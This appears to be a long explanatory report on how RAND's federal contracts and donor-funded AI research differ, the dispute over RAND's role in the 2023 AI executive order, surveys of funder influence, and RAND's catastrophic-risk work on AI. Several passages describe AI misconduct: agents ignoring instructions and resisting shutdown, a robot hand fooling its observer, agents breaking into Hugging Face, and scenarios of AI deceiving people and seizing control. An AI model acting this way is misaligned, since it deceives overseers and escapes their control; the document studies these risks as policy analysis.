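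In practice, Matheny had good reason to spend the money on AI. Open Philanthropy classified all five gifts as work on potential risks from advanced AI. It explained the first by praising his record on technology and security and calling RAND "well-positioned to use such funding to great impact". If he had spent that money on water shortages, Open Philanthropy probably would not have given another $10.5 million six months later.

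But Matheny seems to have been interested in the subject before the gifts. RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), published eight months before the first gift, lists preventing technological disaster as one of his three priorities for RAND. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Georgetown center he used to direct. It already knew his views when it gave to RAND, so it had less need to tell him what to study.

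The amounts were large compared with what an FFRDC can spend on research it initiates. At the average price of defense FFRDC work in fiscal 2021, $27 million would buy about 73 staff years. Even if half of that went to training and the graduate school, the rest would pay for at least four years of the research that Project Air Force initiates.

### What separates the two kinds of work

RAND keeps most of its donor-supported AI research in a different division from its FFRDCs. The Army's center is in the Army Research Division, and the National Defense Research Institute is in the National Security Research Division. The AI centers are in the Global and Emerging Risks division, which RAND (2026) says covers "consequential challenges to civilization and global security". One of these centers studies the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual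 work as well as people.

RAND's broadest range of AI work is at the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST), which succeeded the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center. CAST studies how to keep advanced AI models secure, how much computing power and electricity they need, and how they might help someone misuse biology. It also works on detecting new pandemics and on "mirror life", a hypothetical form of life built from mirror-image molecules that could endanger people, animals and plants. CAST and METR run a project called Canary to evaluate biological and other risks.

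CAST differs most clearly from an FFRDC in the approval its studies need. A donor-funded study at CAST doesn't need a work sponsor or a primary sponsor's approval, and it doesn't use any of the capped staff years. If the study uses only public information, the researchers can usually publish it without asking the Pentagon.

CAST also isn't supposed to have the FFRDCs' special access to data. If a Project Air Force analyst had read the records of the officer's AI agents, including the times they ignored an instruction, she could not copy those records into a CAST report on shutting down AI agents.

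The separation is weakest for staff. RAND says CAST uses researchers from throughout the organization, and that most people can work there full- or part-time. RAND doesn't explain on CAST's page how it separates their CAST work from anything they do for an FFRDC. The analyst could therefore join the CAST study and bring what she remembered. This might improve the study, because she would know which public claims about AI agents were realistic. But if a secret incident had convinced her that shutdown procedures don't work, she couldn't tell readers why she was so sure.

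The two kinds of work could also create a conflict between funders. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired RAND in fiscal 2025. If the office asked the National Defense Research Institute whether to buy Anthropic's models, RAND would be assessing a company in which one of its major donors had invested. The rule against apparent conflicts might apply, but someone would have to decide whether a gift to one RAND division affected a study in another. A competing AI company would probably complain even though the couple's gifts have no connection to the sale and the researchers might never have seen any of the money.

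### The executive order on AI

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. Section 4 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop safety standards and required companies building the most powerful general-purpose models to report on their training and safety tests.

RAND had helped write the executive order, and the extent of its help became a public dispute in December, when Politico published an article about RAND's role and its ties to technology billionaires. Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, later summarized the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Politico reported that a senior RAND information scientist and other staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for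 some provisions.

These accounts differ less than they seem to. An initial recommendation can be several pages of proposed text, and officials may use all of it or almost none. If the public could compare the drafts with the order, it could see how much officials used.

Cruz also cited testimony that Jeff Alstott, who directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, gave to a Senate subcommittee on September 19, 2023. Alstott made six recommendations, and Cruz wrote that the order included all of them. This is consistent with RAND having a lot of influence. But Alstott testified publicly almost six weeks before Biden signed the order, so officials could have taken the ideas from the hearing or already had them.

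It is also unclear who paid for RAND's work on the order. In his letter, Cruz discusses RAND's donors at length but doesn't trace any of their money to the drafts. The first gift had created a research fund for this kind of subject, so it might have paid for some of the researchers' time. The $6 million for Alstott's center came ten months after the order. RAND could also have used its own money or done the work for a federal client.

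### Cruz's accusations

On September 13, 2024, Cruz argued in writing that RAND was motivated to help with the order by its ties to big AI companies, which he thought would benefit, and by its past work for the administration on what he called censorship. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its role in the order and identify the staff involved. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) shows that he also wanted a list of meetings. RAND does not seem to have published a reply. Democrats controlled the committee at the time, so Cruz had little power to force one.

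Some of the letter is accurate. Cruz said Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023, which matches the total of the April and October gifts. If Grantable's list is right, the couple's foundation gave about $10.7 million more than that.

Cruz's claim about Anthropic was out of date. He told Matheny that he was "one of five members" of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and cited an announcement from September 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* does name Matheny among the five original trustees, but he left in December 2023, nine months before Cruz's letter. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's explanation that Matheny wanted "to preempt any potential conflicts of interest" with RAND's policy work.

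Cruz was also wrong to call Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". Its main funders were Moskovitz and Tuna, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI controlled it, though Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic.

Even with these mistakes corrected, a more serious complaint about the autumn of 2023 remains. When Biden signed the order, Matheny, the head of RAND, was a trustee of Anthropic. Tasha McCauley, an adjunct researcher at RAND, was on OpenAI's board, which she left in November. RAND's biggest known AI donor owned part of Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy awarded RAND $10.5 million in the month the order was signed. Matheny's resignation as a trustee in December may have been sensible, but he still had the conflict of interest while RAND was working on the order.

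None of this shows that RAND wrote the order to help those companies. Matheny's role as a trustee gave him no financial interest in Anthropic, although the trust could choose some of the company's directors. The order's reporting rules also applied to Anthropic and OpenAI. A startup with a small model would have had nothing to report, although Cruz thought the order would protect established companies by discouraging new ones.

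The censorship accusation concerns RAND's federal work, not its donors. Cruz cited two Department of Homeland Security contracts, from 2021 and 2022, for research on false and misleading information. He pointed out that RAND got the second without competition, but RAND runs the department's FFRDC, which doesn't have to compete for such work. The contracts show that the department wanted research on misinformation, but they don't show that RAND censored anyone.

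Cruz's complaint was about donor-funded advice, but he also asked for a list of every federal grant and contract on AI or misinformation that RAND had received since January 2021. His request showed that, for any organization with both kinds of funder, a complaint about donor-funded work can lead to scrutiny of its government contracts. An Air Force official who needed Congress's support might prefer an adviser that hadn't drawn a senator's criticism. The damage seems to have been limited, since the Pentagon gave RAND its $452.5 million task order less than two years later.

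The argument has continued since Biden left office. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while working in the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university each month, so Open Philanthropy's money did not ultimately cover his salary. Buchanan said he had followed the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The article acknowledges that Matheny's and Buchanan's ties to CSET don't prove that its donors told them what to think.

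### New questions or borrowed authority

RAND says its topics mostly come from clients and grantmakers, and that it uses donations and its endowment for projects "either too new or too urgent" for traditional clients.

That describes some of CAST's work well. No Pentagon office is obviously responsible for mirror life, or for AI agents that escape a company's control and spread through civilian networks. CAST could study either question without narrowing it to suit a sponsor. RAND's page *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* features a September 2026 paper on American strategy for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. That paper would have been hard to request through a process that needs clear requirements and a schedule. The same page features a war game about using AI in a conflict between the United States and China. The military might well have ordered that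 war game anyway.

The less flattering explanation is that donors were paying for RAND's reputation. Officials know that its researchers handle secret information and are supposed to be free of commercial interests. An official would probably take a RAND draft on AI more seriously than the same draft from a new nonprofit, even if the same donor had paid for both. Open Philanthropy seems to have understood this, given its remark about "great impact".

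There is nothing wrong with donors wanting policymakers to read the research they fund, and many of them give to universities for the same reason. The problem arises when officials can't tell whether the government or donors funded the advice RAND gives them. The bomber basing study named the Air Force as its sponsor on the title page, so readers could discount conclusions that seemed too convenient for the Air Force. A paragraph that RAND drafted for an executive order doesn't show who funded the work.

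RAND's explanation seems to fit CAST's published research better. Matheny's concerns came before the gifts, he controlled how to spend them, and FFRDC sponsors had no obvious way to commission much of the work. The executive order better supports the other explanation, because donor-funded researchers may have helped write rules for an industry in which their donor had invested. But no evidence has emerged that Open Philanthropy asked for any provision, or that RAND would have given different advice without its money.

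RAND as a whole could also displease these donors without risking much of its revenue. Coefficient Giving's two known gifts in fiscal 2025, worth $12.5 million, were less than 3% of RAND's revenue. RAND drew almost as much, $10.7 million, from investments that its trustees control. CAST depends much more on the gifts. If they stopped, Matheny couldn't simply move CAST's researchers onto Air Force money, because each project would need a sponsor who wanted it. He could use the investment income to keep some of them, but RAND has other uses for that money.

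The confusion over who is speaking would be easier to fix. Whenever RAND gives the White House substantial draft text for an order, it could record who asked for the work and who paid for the researchers' time, then publish that record once the president signs the order. The White House might not want to reveal how it wrote an order. But if RAND had done this in 2023, Cruz would have known whether the donors had paid for the drafts, and RAND could have pointed to the record instead of disputing the word "substantial".

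## What surveys and statistics show about funder influence

A single dispute, such as the one over the Iraq planning study, can't show how often funders influence research. A few studies have tried to measure this across many researchers or organizations. They cover British policy evaluations, health trials, corporate gifts and nuclear policy, so their numbers don't apply directly to FFRDCs or to grants for AI research, but they give some idea of when a funder's influence is strongest.

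### Who sets the question

Academics who evaluate policies for the British government are in a similar position to researchers at an FFRDC, because officials pay them to judge something the government is doing. The LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed these academics about pressure from officials in *Evaluation under contract* (2014). The group emailed 357 academics it had identified from university websites and from online reports the government had commissioned since 2005, and 204 replied.

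The academics said who had set their research questions and whether their final report supported the policy.

| Who set the research questions | Number of academics | Reports that supported the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 80 | 50% |
| Government and researchers together | 44 | 57% |
| Researchers | 43 | 23% |

This was the only stage of the research where the group found that government involvement made a clear difference. The gap is too large to be due to chance.

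The academics' comments suggest how funders might influence results. One said officials would not let the researchers compare a government program with a realistic control group. Another said officials had changed the choice of case studies, which made people who sympathized with the policy more likely to be included. Researchers in either position could report all their results honestly and still make the program look better than it was.

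The gap of 27 percentage points between the first and last rows probably overstates how much officials changed the conclusions by setting the questions. Officials may have written detailed questions mainly for programs that were already going well, academics who insist on designing their own research may be harder to please, or the reports that support a policy may be correct.

### Changes to drafts

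Just over half of the academics said officials had asked for at least one substantial change to a draft, meaning a change to how a finding was interpreted or how much weight it received. Of those, about three-quarters reached a compromise, a fifth made the changes, and 5% refused.

Officials' requests for changes don't seem to have produced more supportive reports. About 52% of the academics who compromised wrote a supportive report, compared with 46% of those who received no requests, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Only two of the 13 who simply made the changes wrote a supportive report, perhaps because officials ask for changes mainly when a draft is critical.

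However, the group recorded only whether each report was supportive overall. If officials persuaded an academic to turn a scathing report into a mildly critical one, the report would still count as critical. RAND's book on Iraq would also count as critical, despite its gentler wording.

Requests for changes also vary a lot. Pleger and Sager (2016), who study policy evaluation, argue that researchers need to distinguish between types of pressure and influence. In one case from the British survey, officials demanded figures to make a program look better, then emailed and phoned four or five times a day to get them taken out. The figures were cut from the executive summary.

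The survey's main weakness is that academics were describing their own behavior, and some may have exaggerated how well they resisted pressure from funders to protect their reputation for independence. The survey also left out commercial consultants, none of whom had answered the researchers' early emails. A consultant who needs another contract next year may be a better comparison for an FFRDC researcher than a professor with a university salary.

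The group rated 58% of the consultants' reports as positive about the policy, compared with 52% of academics' reports and 62% of those by the government's own staff. One would expect this order if dependence on the government made researchers kinder to it, but the differences are small and could be due to chance.

### Delayed and unwelcome findings

*He who pays the piper calls the tune* (McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues, 2021) surveyed health researchers about whether a funder had tried to suppress the results of a particular trial. The trials tested ways to improve people's diet, exercise or sexual health, or to reduce smoking, drinking and drug use. Researchers from 104 of the 208 trials replied. Of the 98 who answered the questions about suppression, 18 reported at least one of seven kinds of interference.

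Nine respondents said their funder was reluctant to publish because it considered the results unfavorable. Six said their funder asked them to change their conclusions, and five reported a delay until a more favorable time, such as after an election.

The true rate could be much higher or lower than 18%, because half of the authors didn't reply. It would be 9% if none of the nonrespondents had experienced suppression and 59% if all of them had. The survey would also have missed any trial whose funder stopped publication completely, because McCrabb and colleagues found the authors through published papers.

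They compared their result with those of three earlier surveys.

| Researchers surveyed | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of health trials, several countries | Interference by the funder of one trial | 18% |
| Public health researchers, Australia | Suppression by a government funder within 5.5 years | 21% |
| Federal government scientists, Canada | A request to leave findings out of a report within five years | 24% |
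| Ecologists and conservation scientists, Australia | Suppression of information | 34% in government, 30% in industry, 5% in universities |

The first three figures measure different things. A researcher may complete several projects in five years, so 18% for a single trial suggests more frequent interference than 21% over more than five years. Among the ecologists, employer seems to have mattered a lot. FFRDC researchers don't work for the government, but they depend on it much more than university researchers do, so their rate might fall between those of government and university researchers.

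In the health survey, no researcher with philanthropic funding reported interference, compared with 28% of those funded by ordinary government agencies and 19% of those funded by government agencies dedicated to research. But few of the researchers had foundation money. None with industry money reported interference either, which does not show that tobacco or food companies never pressure scientists.

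Even a temporary delay in publication can do a lot of damage. McCrabb and colleagues cite an inquiry by Stephen Sedley, a former judge, into late publication of research for the British government. Sedley found that Parliament had made a critical decision about a minimum price for alcohol without some of the main evidence, which the Department of Health had deliberately delayed.

### Do gifts buy support?

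A donor's influence is harder to observe than an agency's. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) looked for donor influence in the public comments that companies and nonprofits send to federal agencies about proposed regulations. Agencies have to consider these comments and may trust a charity more than a company with money at stake, so companies have a reason to want charities to support their position.

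Economists matched comments on regulations from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of gifts from large companies' foundations. The data covered 892 companies and about 11,000 nonprofits. In a typical year, the chance that any one company and nonprofit would comment on the same regulation was 0.175%. It was 76% higher if the company's foundation had given the nonprofit money that year or the year before.

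Bertrand and colleagues compared each company and nonprofit with the same pair in other years, because companies may give to nonprofits that already share their interests. A drug company might support health charities, for example, and both would comment on health regulations anyway. A permanent shared interest would lead a pair to comment on the same regulations whether or not there had been a recent gift, so it could not explain the increase.

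The increase fell to 46% when the economists also adjusted for years in which a company or nonprofit was unusually active, with more gifts and more comments overall. They then looked at gifts made the year after the comments. If companies were rewarding nonprofits for their support, or if the two were gradually becoming closer, these later gifts should also have been more common when both had commented. In the strictest version of the test, they weren't, which makes it more likely that the gifts helped cause the comments.

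The evidence that gifts changed what nonprofits wrote is much weaker. The economists used software to measure how similar the wording of two comments was. After a gift, the nonprofit's comment was slightly more like the company's, by about 6% of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the similarity normally varies). That figure comes from comparing the same nonprofit and company over time, and a result that strong would occur between 5% and 10% of the time if gifts had no effect. The two comments were no closer in how negative they were about the regulation.

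Bank of America's $150,000 gift to the Greenlining Institute in 2010 shows why evidence of funder influence is hard to interpret. The institute works to make housing and loans more affordable for poor families and minorities. The next year, it and the bank both objected to a mortgage regulation because borrowers would struggle to afford the down payments. The institute had good reason to object even without the gift, but the gift may have paid for the staff time to do so.

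Some nonprofits seem to have sold their support. The Florida conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, received $225,000 from a power company and filed comments copied from the company's lobbying materials. The conference's director later said that supporting the utilities was a condition of getting the money.

A company's gifts to nonprofits can mislead regulators even if every nonprofit is sincere, because regulators hear more from the nonprofits that agree with the company and may not know why. Bertrand and colleagues found that an agency's explanation of its final regulation was more similar to a company's comment when a nonprofit the company had recently funded also commented.

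The effect may be smaller at think tanks. Nonprofits that do research or work on policy seemed less responsive to gifts than other nonprofits, though the evidence was marginal. Most corporate giving also seems to have nonpolitical purposes. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated that about 6.3% of it may be politically motivated.

### Self-censorship by nuclear analysts

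The closest comparison to AI think tanks comes from nuclear weapons policy. In *No such thing as a free donation?*, Egeland and Pelopidas (2022) checked the donors of 45 leading foreign policy and defense think tanks. All of them had taken money from companies that work on nuclear weapons systems or from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence.

This is less alarming than it sounds because the second category includes every member of NATO, so even a grant from Norway's foreign ministry would count. All 45 think tanks had this kind of funding, which left no group without it for comparison. Other evidence was therefore needed to find out what effect the funding had, beyond the fact that it was common.

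In interviews with nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants for funders, all but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves. Asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers wouldn't like it, one said "all the time". Direct censorship was rarer, but one researcher said a director had canceled their project because of pressure from its main funder.

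The grant managers' accounts are especially useful because funders seldom admit to using their money for influence. One manager, who had worked for the foreign ministry of a country protected by American nuclear weapons, said the ministry's main deterrent was its ability to refuse future funding to a think tank that was "very disloyal".

Thirteen interviews can't show how common any of this is. Egeland and Pelopidas found some interviewees through recommendations from others, and analysts with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. Both researchers also criticize current nuclear policy, and their research program refuses money from organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons. They didn't examine donors who favor disarmament, whose grantees might also avoid some conclusions.

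The paper argues that donors have the most influence through their choice of whom to fund. An analyst who believes in nuclear deterrence can write exactly what they think and still have a successful career, while one who doesn't may never get a job in the field. Funders can also neglect a question without changing anyone's conclusions. The paper cites historical research showing that NATO officials agreed in the 1980s to hold up funding for studies of nuclear winter.

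Having several donors may not protect researchers' independence. One analyst thought it gave researchers more freedom, but another said that trying to satisfy donors who disagreed with each other had reduced the analyst's own argument to a bland consensus. If Anthropic's stock listing creates dozens of new AI donors, think tanks could have the same difficulty satisfying them all.

### Think tanks that name no donors

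Studies like these depend on knowing who paid for the research, which many American think tanks don't disclose. The Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) covers 75 leading foreign policy think tanks. Thirty of them disclose nothing about their donors, according to *Weapons makers, foreign states lavish $32 million on US think tanks*, an article in the institute's magazine, Responsible Statecraft. The article also cites a survey by On Think Tanks in which 35% of North American think tanks disclosed their funding, compared with 58% in Africa and 67% in Asia.

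Disclosure can also be vague. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money*, which introduced the tracker with a smaller group of 50 think tanks, found that only a few listed exact amounts. Many use ranges instead. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a corporate member in the top category might have given $100,000 or $10 million.

The think tanks that disclose their funding received more than $25 million from foreign governments and $7 million from Pentagon contractors in 2024. One of those contractors was MITRE, which runs FFRDCs and gave $710,000. The Center for a New American Security received $1.42 million from contractors that year and has also had a grant from Open Philanthropy for work on AI.

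Quincy campaigns against what it considers a militarized foreign policy, and it suggests that this money might explain why so many think tanks supported the war with Iran. The figures don't show that, partly because some of the war's strongest supporters disclose no donors, so outsiders don't know whether weapons companies fund them. Those companies may also choose to fund analysts who already favor military action.

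The tracker is also of little help with AI, because it leaves out foundations and individual donors. A think tank that got all its money from Coefficient Giving would appear to have no funding from the sources Quincy tracks.

### Contracts and grants compared

The evidence partly supports the expectation that agencies use their contracts to change or delay reports, while donors rely on choosing whom to fund. The British academics and health researchers described requests to rewrite conclusions and wait for a better time to publish, while the nuclear analysts mostly described avoiding topics. But the strongest result for government contracts was also about choosing the question, so officials may have most of their influence before they see a draft.

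Some of the apparent difference may also come from what the researchers asked. The British survey had detailed questions about drafts but none about which subjects academics had decided never to propose. If it had included one, their answers might have been more like those of the nuclear analysts.

The two kinds of funding also overlap. Egeland and Pelopidas note that much of a typical think tank's research money comes from contracts for specified work. According to Responsible Statecraft, the United Arab Emirates gave the Center for a New American Security $250,000 in 2016 for a report on drone exports. The center's chief executive sent the country's ambassador a proposal and asked whether it was "what you had in mind". This arrangement is much closer to an Air Force office ordering a study than to general support.

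An outside researcher could make a fairer comparison by questioning RAND staff who have worked on both federal and donor-funded projects. For each kind of project, respondents could say anonymously which topics they had avoided and what changes the funder had requested. Both kinds of project would have the same management and peer review, so differences in the answers would be easier to attribute to the funder.

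### Applying the results to FFRDCs and AI grants

The British result about research questions probably applies to FFRDCs, since their sponsors also approve the question and the methods. The effect could be much larger or smaller, because FFRDC researchers depend more on their sponsor than academics do but are protected by a long agreement. The British group also thought that specialist research managers inside government helped protect academics from officials who wanted good news. A primary sponsor could protect an FFRDC in the same way, although it relies on those officials' ratings.

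The 18% figure from health research is much harder to apply to defense FFRDCs, because a military study may never be meant for the public, whereas scientists expect to publish their trials. Defense funders can also cite security to withhold a finding, which the funder of an exercise trial can't do, so blocked reports may well be more common there than in health research.

Researchers could reuse the method from the study of corporate gifts to study AI grants. Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants with dates, and think tanks send public comments on proposed AI regulations. Researchers could check whether a think tank becomes more likely to comment after a grant, and whether its comments move closer to the donor's stated views. The results would be less certain because there are far fewer AI think tanks than the 11,000 nonprofits in the original study, and multi-year grants leave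 fewer changes in funding to compare.

Most of the funders in the nuclear interview study wanted to keep nuclear weapons, so analysts were wary of questioning deterrence. In AI policy, many donors worry about catastrophe, so analysts who think the danger is exaggerated may stay quiet. At a think tank funded by AI companies, analysts who want to stop those companies from building their next model could stay quiet instead. A survey of AI researchers would need to ask about both kinds of pressure.

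## What each side has published on catastrophic AI risk

It is much easier to check what researchers have published than what they have avoided. RAND's homeland security center, one of its four federally funded research and development centers, has published *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan, et al., 2024), a long report on whether AI and five other dangers could wreck civilization or end the human race. The Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate, which the report names as its funder on an opening page, bought the study under a task order with the same title.

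### The law that ordered it

Congress requested the assessment in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which it passed with bipartisan support in December 2022. The act defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm civilization or set it back worldwide, and an existential risk as the potential for human extinction. Under these definitions, if AI took permanent control of the world but left everyone alive, that would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

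The act gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to report to Congress and requires a new report every ten years. Each report must include experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. It must also analyze each of the most worrying threats, with separate estimates where these are "reasonably feasible and credible". The department then has to plan how to keep civilians alive after a catastrophe.

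The act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change and threats from "emerging technologies", but not AI by name. The department and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) seem to have added AI themselves when they asked RAND for the study, and officials less interested in AI could have read "emerging technologies" differently.

The department's assessment was due on December 23, 2023. Pielke (2024) wrote in *Global Existential Risks* on November 13, 2024 that the department had published it two weeks earlier, which made it about ten months late.

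### Six dangers and one set of questions

RAND's team of 19 searched research databases for unclassified studies of the six dangers and summarized what they found. Two people worked on AI and three worked on supervolcanoes.

Each chapter covers how the danger might develop, what harm it could do, how good the evidence is, and what could reduce the risk. The team considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and reduced human capability. Human capability includes people's health and their control over their environment, so a danger could count as catastrophic without killing many people.

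| Danger | What the assessment says about likelihood | Expected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
| Asteroids and comets | A strike that devastates the world about every 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Climate change | Less than a 1% chance of warming above 4°C | Increasing |
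| Pandemics | Natural pandemics will increase, but there is little evidence about engineered ones | Increasing |
| Supervolcanoes | An eruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |

RAND chose not to make probabilities its main result. AI has no record comparable to the asteroids astronomers can track or the eruptions geologists can date. RAND argued that asking experts to guess wouldn't help much because they would have so little evidence to use. It also thought that ranking all six dangers by probability would hide important differences between them.

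Declining to give a number, however, makes it harder to compare AI with other dangers. The AI chapter cites a study in which 80 people estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. By the assessment's own figures, the chance of a devastating asteroid strike over 30 years is about 0.0003%. Even if the AI estimate were a thousand times too high, an AI catastrophe would still be more likely. RAND's reasoning suggests that the two numbers aren't comparable, since one comes from astronomy and the other from opinion. Many of the 80 also had a background in studying existential risk, which may have made them more worried than most people. These are good reasons to distrust the 5%, but FEMA still has to decide how much effort to put into each danger.

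The law required an estimate of the total risk, with no exception for poor evidence. RAND did not include that estimate in its list of tasks, but the duty was the department's, and the department could have met it some other way.

### What the assessment said about AI

The AI chapter treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical effect of its own, so it can cause a catastrophe only through the people who use it or the systems that depend on it.

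AI can fail by pursuing a goal that only approximates what people want. The chapter describes a 2017 experiment by Paul Christiano and his colleagues, who trained a robot hand to grab a ball. A person watched through a camera and rewarded the hand when it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which fooled the observer. AI can also fail in conditions that its training didn't cover, or when an attacker feeds it misleading data.

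The paper then describes how these failures could lead to particular catastrophes. It says AI is unlikely to launch a nuclear weapon by itself. A likelier path to nuclear war, according to the paper, is that a faulty AI system falsely reports incoming enemy missiles and a leader fires back.

On pandemics, the chapter cites RAND's own work by Mouton, Lucas and Guest on AI and biological attacks, in which a language model suggested a way to spread toxins and a cover story for someone trying to get hold of a dangerous pathogen. The chapter adds that an attacker would need the equipment to make the weapon as well as the information. The authors found too little evidence to conclude that AI would turn any of these dangers into a global catastrophe within 30 years.

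The chapter is fairly critical of AI companies. It quotes a researcher who argues that they can profit from complicated models without bearing the consequences of the models' mistakes. It also lists a pause in AI development among the ways to reduce the risk, though it doesn't recommend one. A federal sponsor paid for the report, which is public.

The chapter also calls President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI a step toward safer systems. The passage doesn't mention that RAND staff helped draft parts of the order.

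### Two paragraphs on losing control

The assessment spends two paragraphs on the possibility that AI takes over and leaves people powerless. It concludes that nobody can know how likely this is over a century, but that there is "no compelling evidence" it could happen in the next 30 years. It calls such scenarios thought exercises without empirical support.

The lack of compelling evidence for an AI takeover doesn't make one unlikely, because by the chapter's own account there is little evidence about AI risk of any kind. Geologists can be reassured when they see no sign of an eruption because they know what the signs are, but it is much less clear what the early signs of an AI takeover would be.

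The paper also raises the question of what an AI system outside human control would have to do for the result to count as a global catastrophe. Its method treats losing control over one's environment as a harm in itself, which suggests that a lasting AI takeover would qualify even if nobody died, though a single escaped system would fall far short.

The assessment's AI chapter offers emergency planners very little. It calls response and recovery, which make up most of FEMA's job, "not applicable" because an AI catastrophe could happen in too many unknown ways. For supervolcanoes, the assessment lists even speculative ideas, such as containing the ash with "stratospheric tents or sky bots".

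Parts of the chapter are also out of date. Its examples of language models include GPT-4 and PaLM, which are now several generations old. OpenAI's agents later broke into Hugging Face. This was far less serious than an AI takeover of the world, but researchers can now study real incidents of AI agents doing serious things nobody wanted.

An earlier forecast from the same center looks similarly dated. In NISO's *Artificial Intelligence and Critical Infrastructure (Rand Analysis)* (2024), Daniel Gerstein and Erin Leidy expected that AI would "very likely" still be narrow after ten years. The catastrophic risk assessment defines narrow AI as AI that works in a single domain, such as classifying images. But the same chapter describes people using language models to suggest medical diagnoses, summarize product reviews and detect fraud, so the category already fit poorly in 2024.

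### Could AI kill everyone?

Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, who worked on the assessment's AI and nuclear chapters respectively, also wrote *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with Michael Vermeer, another RAND scientist. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he proposed the project himself. This suggests that RAND paid for it with its own money or a gift, but doesn't prove it, because researchers also persuade agencies to fund their ideas.

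The three researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival, because people are too adaptable, numerous and spread out. They then tried to disprove this by working out how AI might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change to kill everyone.

Even if AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

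The team was more worried about disease. They thought a combination of engineered pathogens could come close to killing everyone it infected, and that AI could spread the pathogens around the world quickly. Even so, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to rebuild the population. The hardest part of causing extinction would be reaching communities that had cut themselves off.

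The team also found that a few hundred million tons of certain industrial gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. People already produce a greater mass of plastic than that every year. These gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles.

To succeed in any of these scenarios, an AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps by accident. He notes that developers have already observed AI that can scheme and deceive.

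The finding about the industrial gases shows a limit of the federal assessment's method. The assessment's AI chapter summarizes existing literature, so it can only report dangers that somebody has already written about, while Vermeer's team could look for new ones. The chapter's environmental examples are mostly familiar, such as AI that clears forests to grow more crops or uses a great deal of electricity.

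But his team also asked the narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone. They ignored whether it would try, as well as any disaster that left survivors, so they had no reason to consider a world in which people stayed alive but never regained control.

### Later reports

Two other RAND publications do address loss of control. One is *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 paper by Somani and three colleagues that is listed on Longterm Wiki. Judging by its title, it covers the planning that the federal assessment called inapplicable a year earlier.

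In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) warn that people could gradually hand over decisions to AI without any single change looking catastrophic. They recommend that organizations and governments track how many of their important decision-makers are still human and check whether people could take over again if necessary. For example, an agency that had replaced its analysts with AI might find that nobody left on the staff knew how to do the work.

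Some of RAND's other work describes the danger in terms of national advantage. In July, Jackson (2026) argued in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive AI strategy. *Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 paper from RAND's donor-supported AI center, CAST, examines how the United States can secure a geopolitical advantage. It reports that a growing number of experts think superintelligence is possible, which makes the 2024 forecast of another decade of narrow AI look even less reliable.

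The RAND division that includes the Pentagon's National Defense Research Institute also lists a research agenda on what AI means for defense against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is close to the assessment's description of AI as making existing dangers worse.

Outside RAND, CNAS published *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer on AI catastrophes and national security by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers. They wrote that the debate about large-scale AI risks was too confused for policymakers to tell which threats to deal with first. In May 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Converging Risks*, which covers how AI changes the dangers from biology, cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. It grew out of meetings with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a pause in training more powerful AI.

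The Federation of American Scientists' shorter guide for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), warns of large-scale cyberattacks, fake media and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also describes AI's benefits, including better forecasting and more efficient government. Its opening is less alarming than one might expect from an organization that worked so closely with advocates of a pause.

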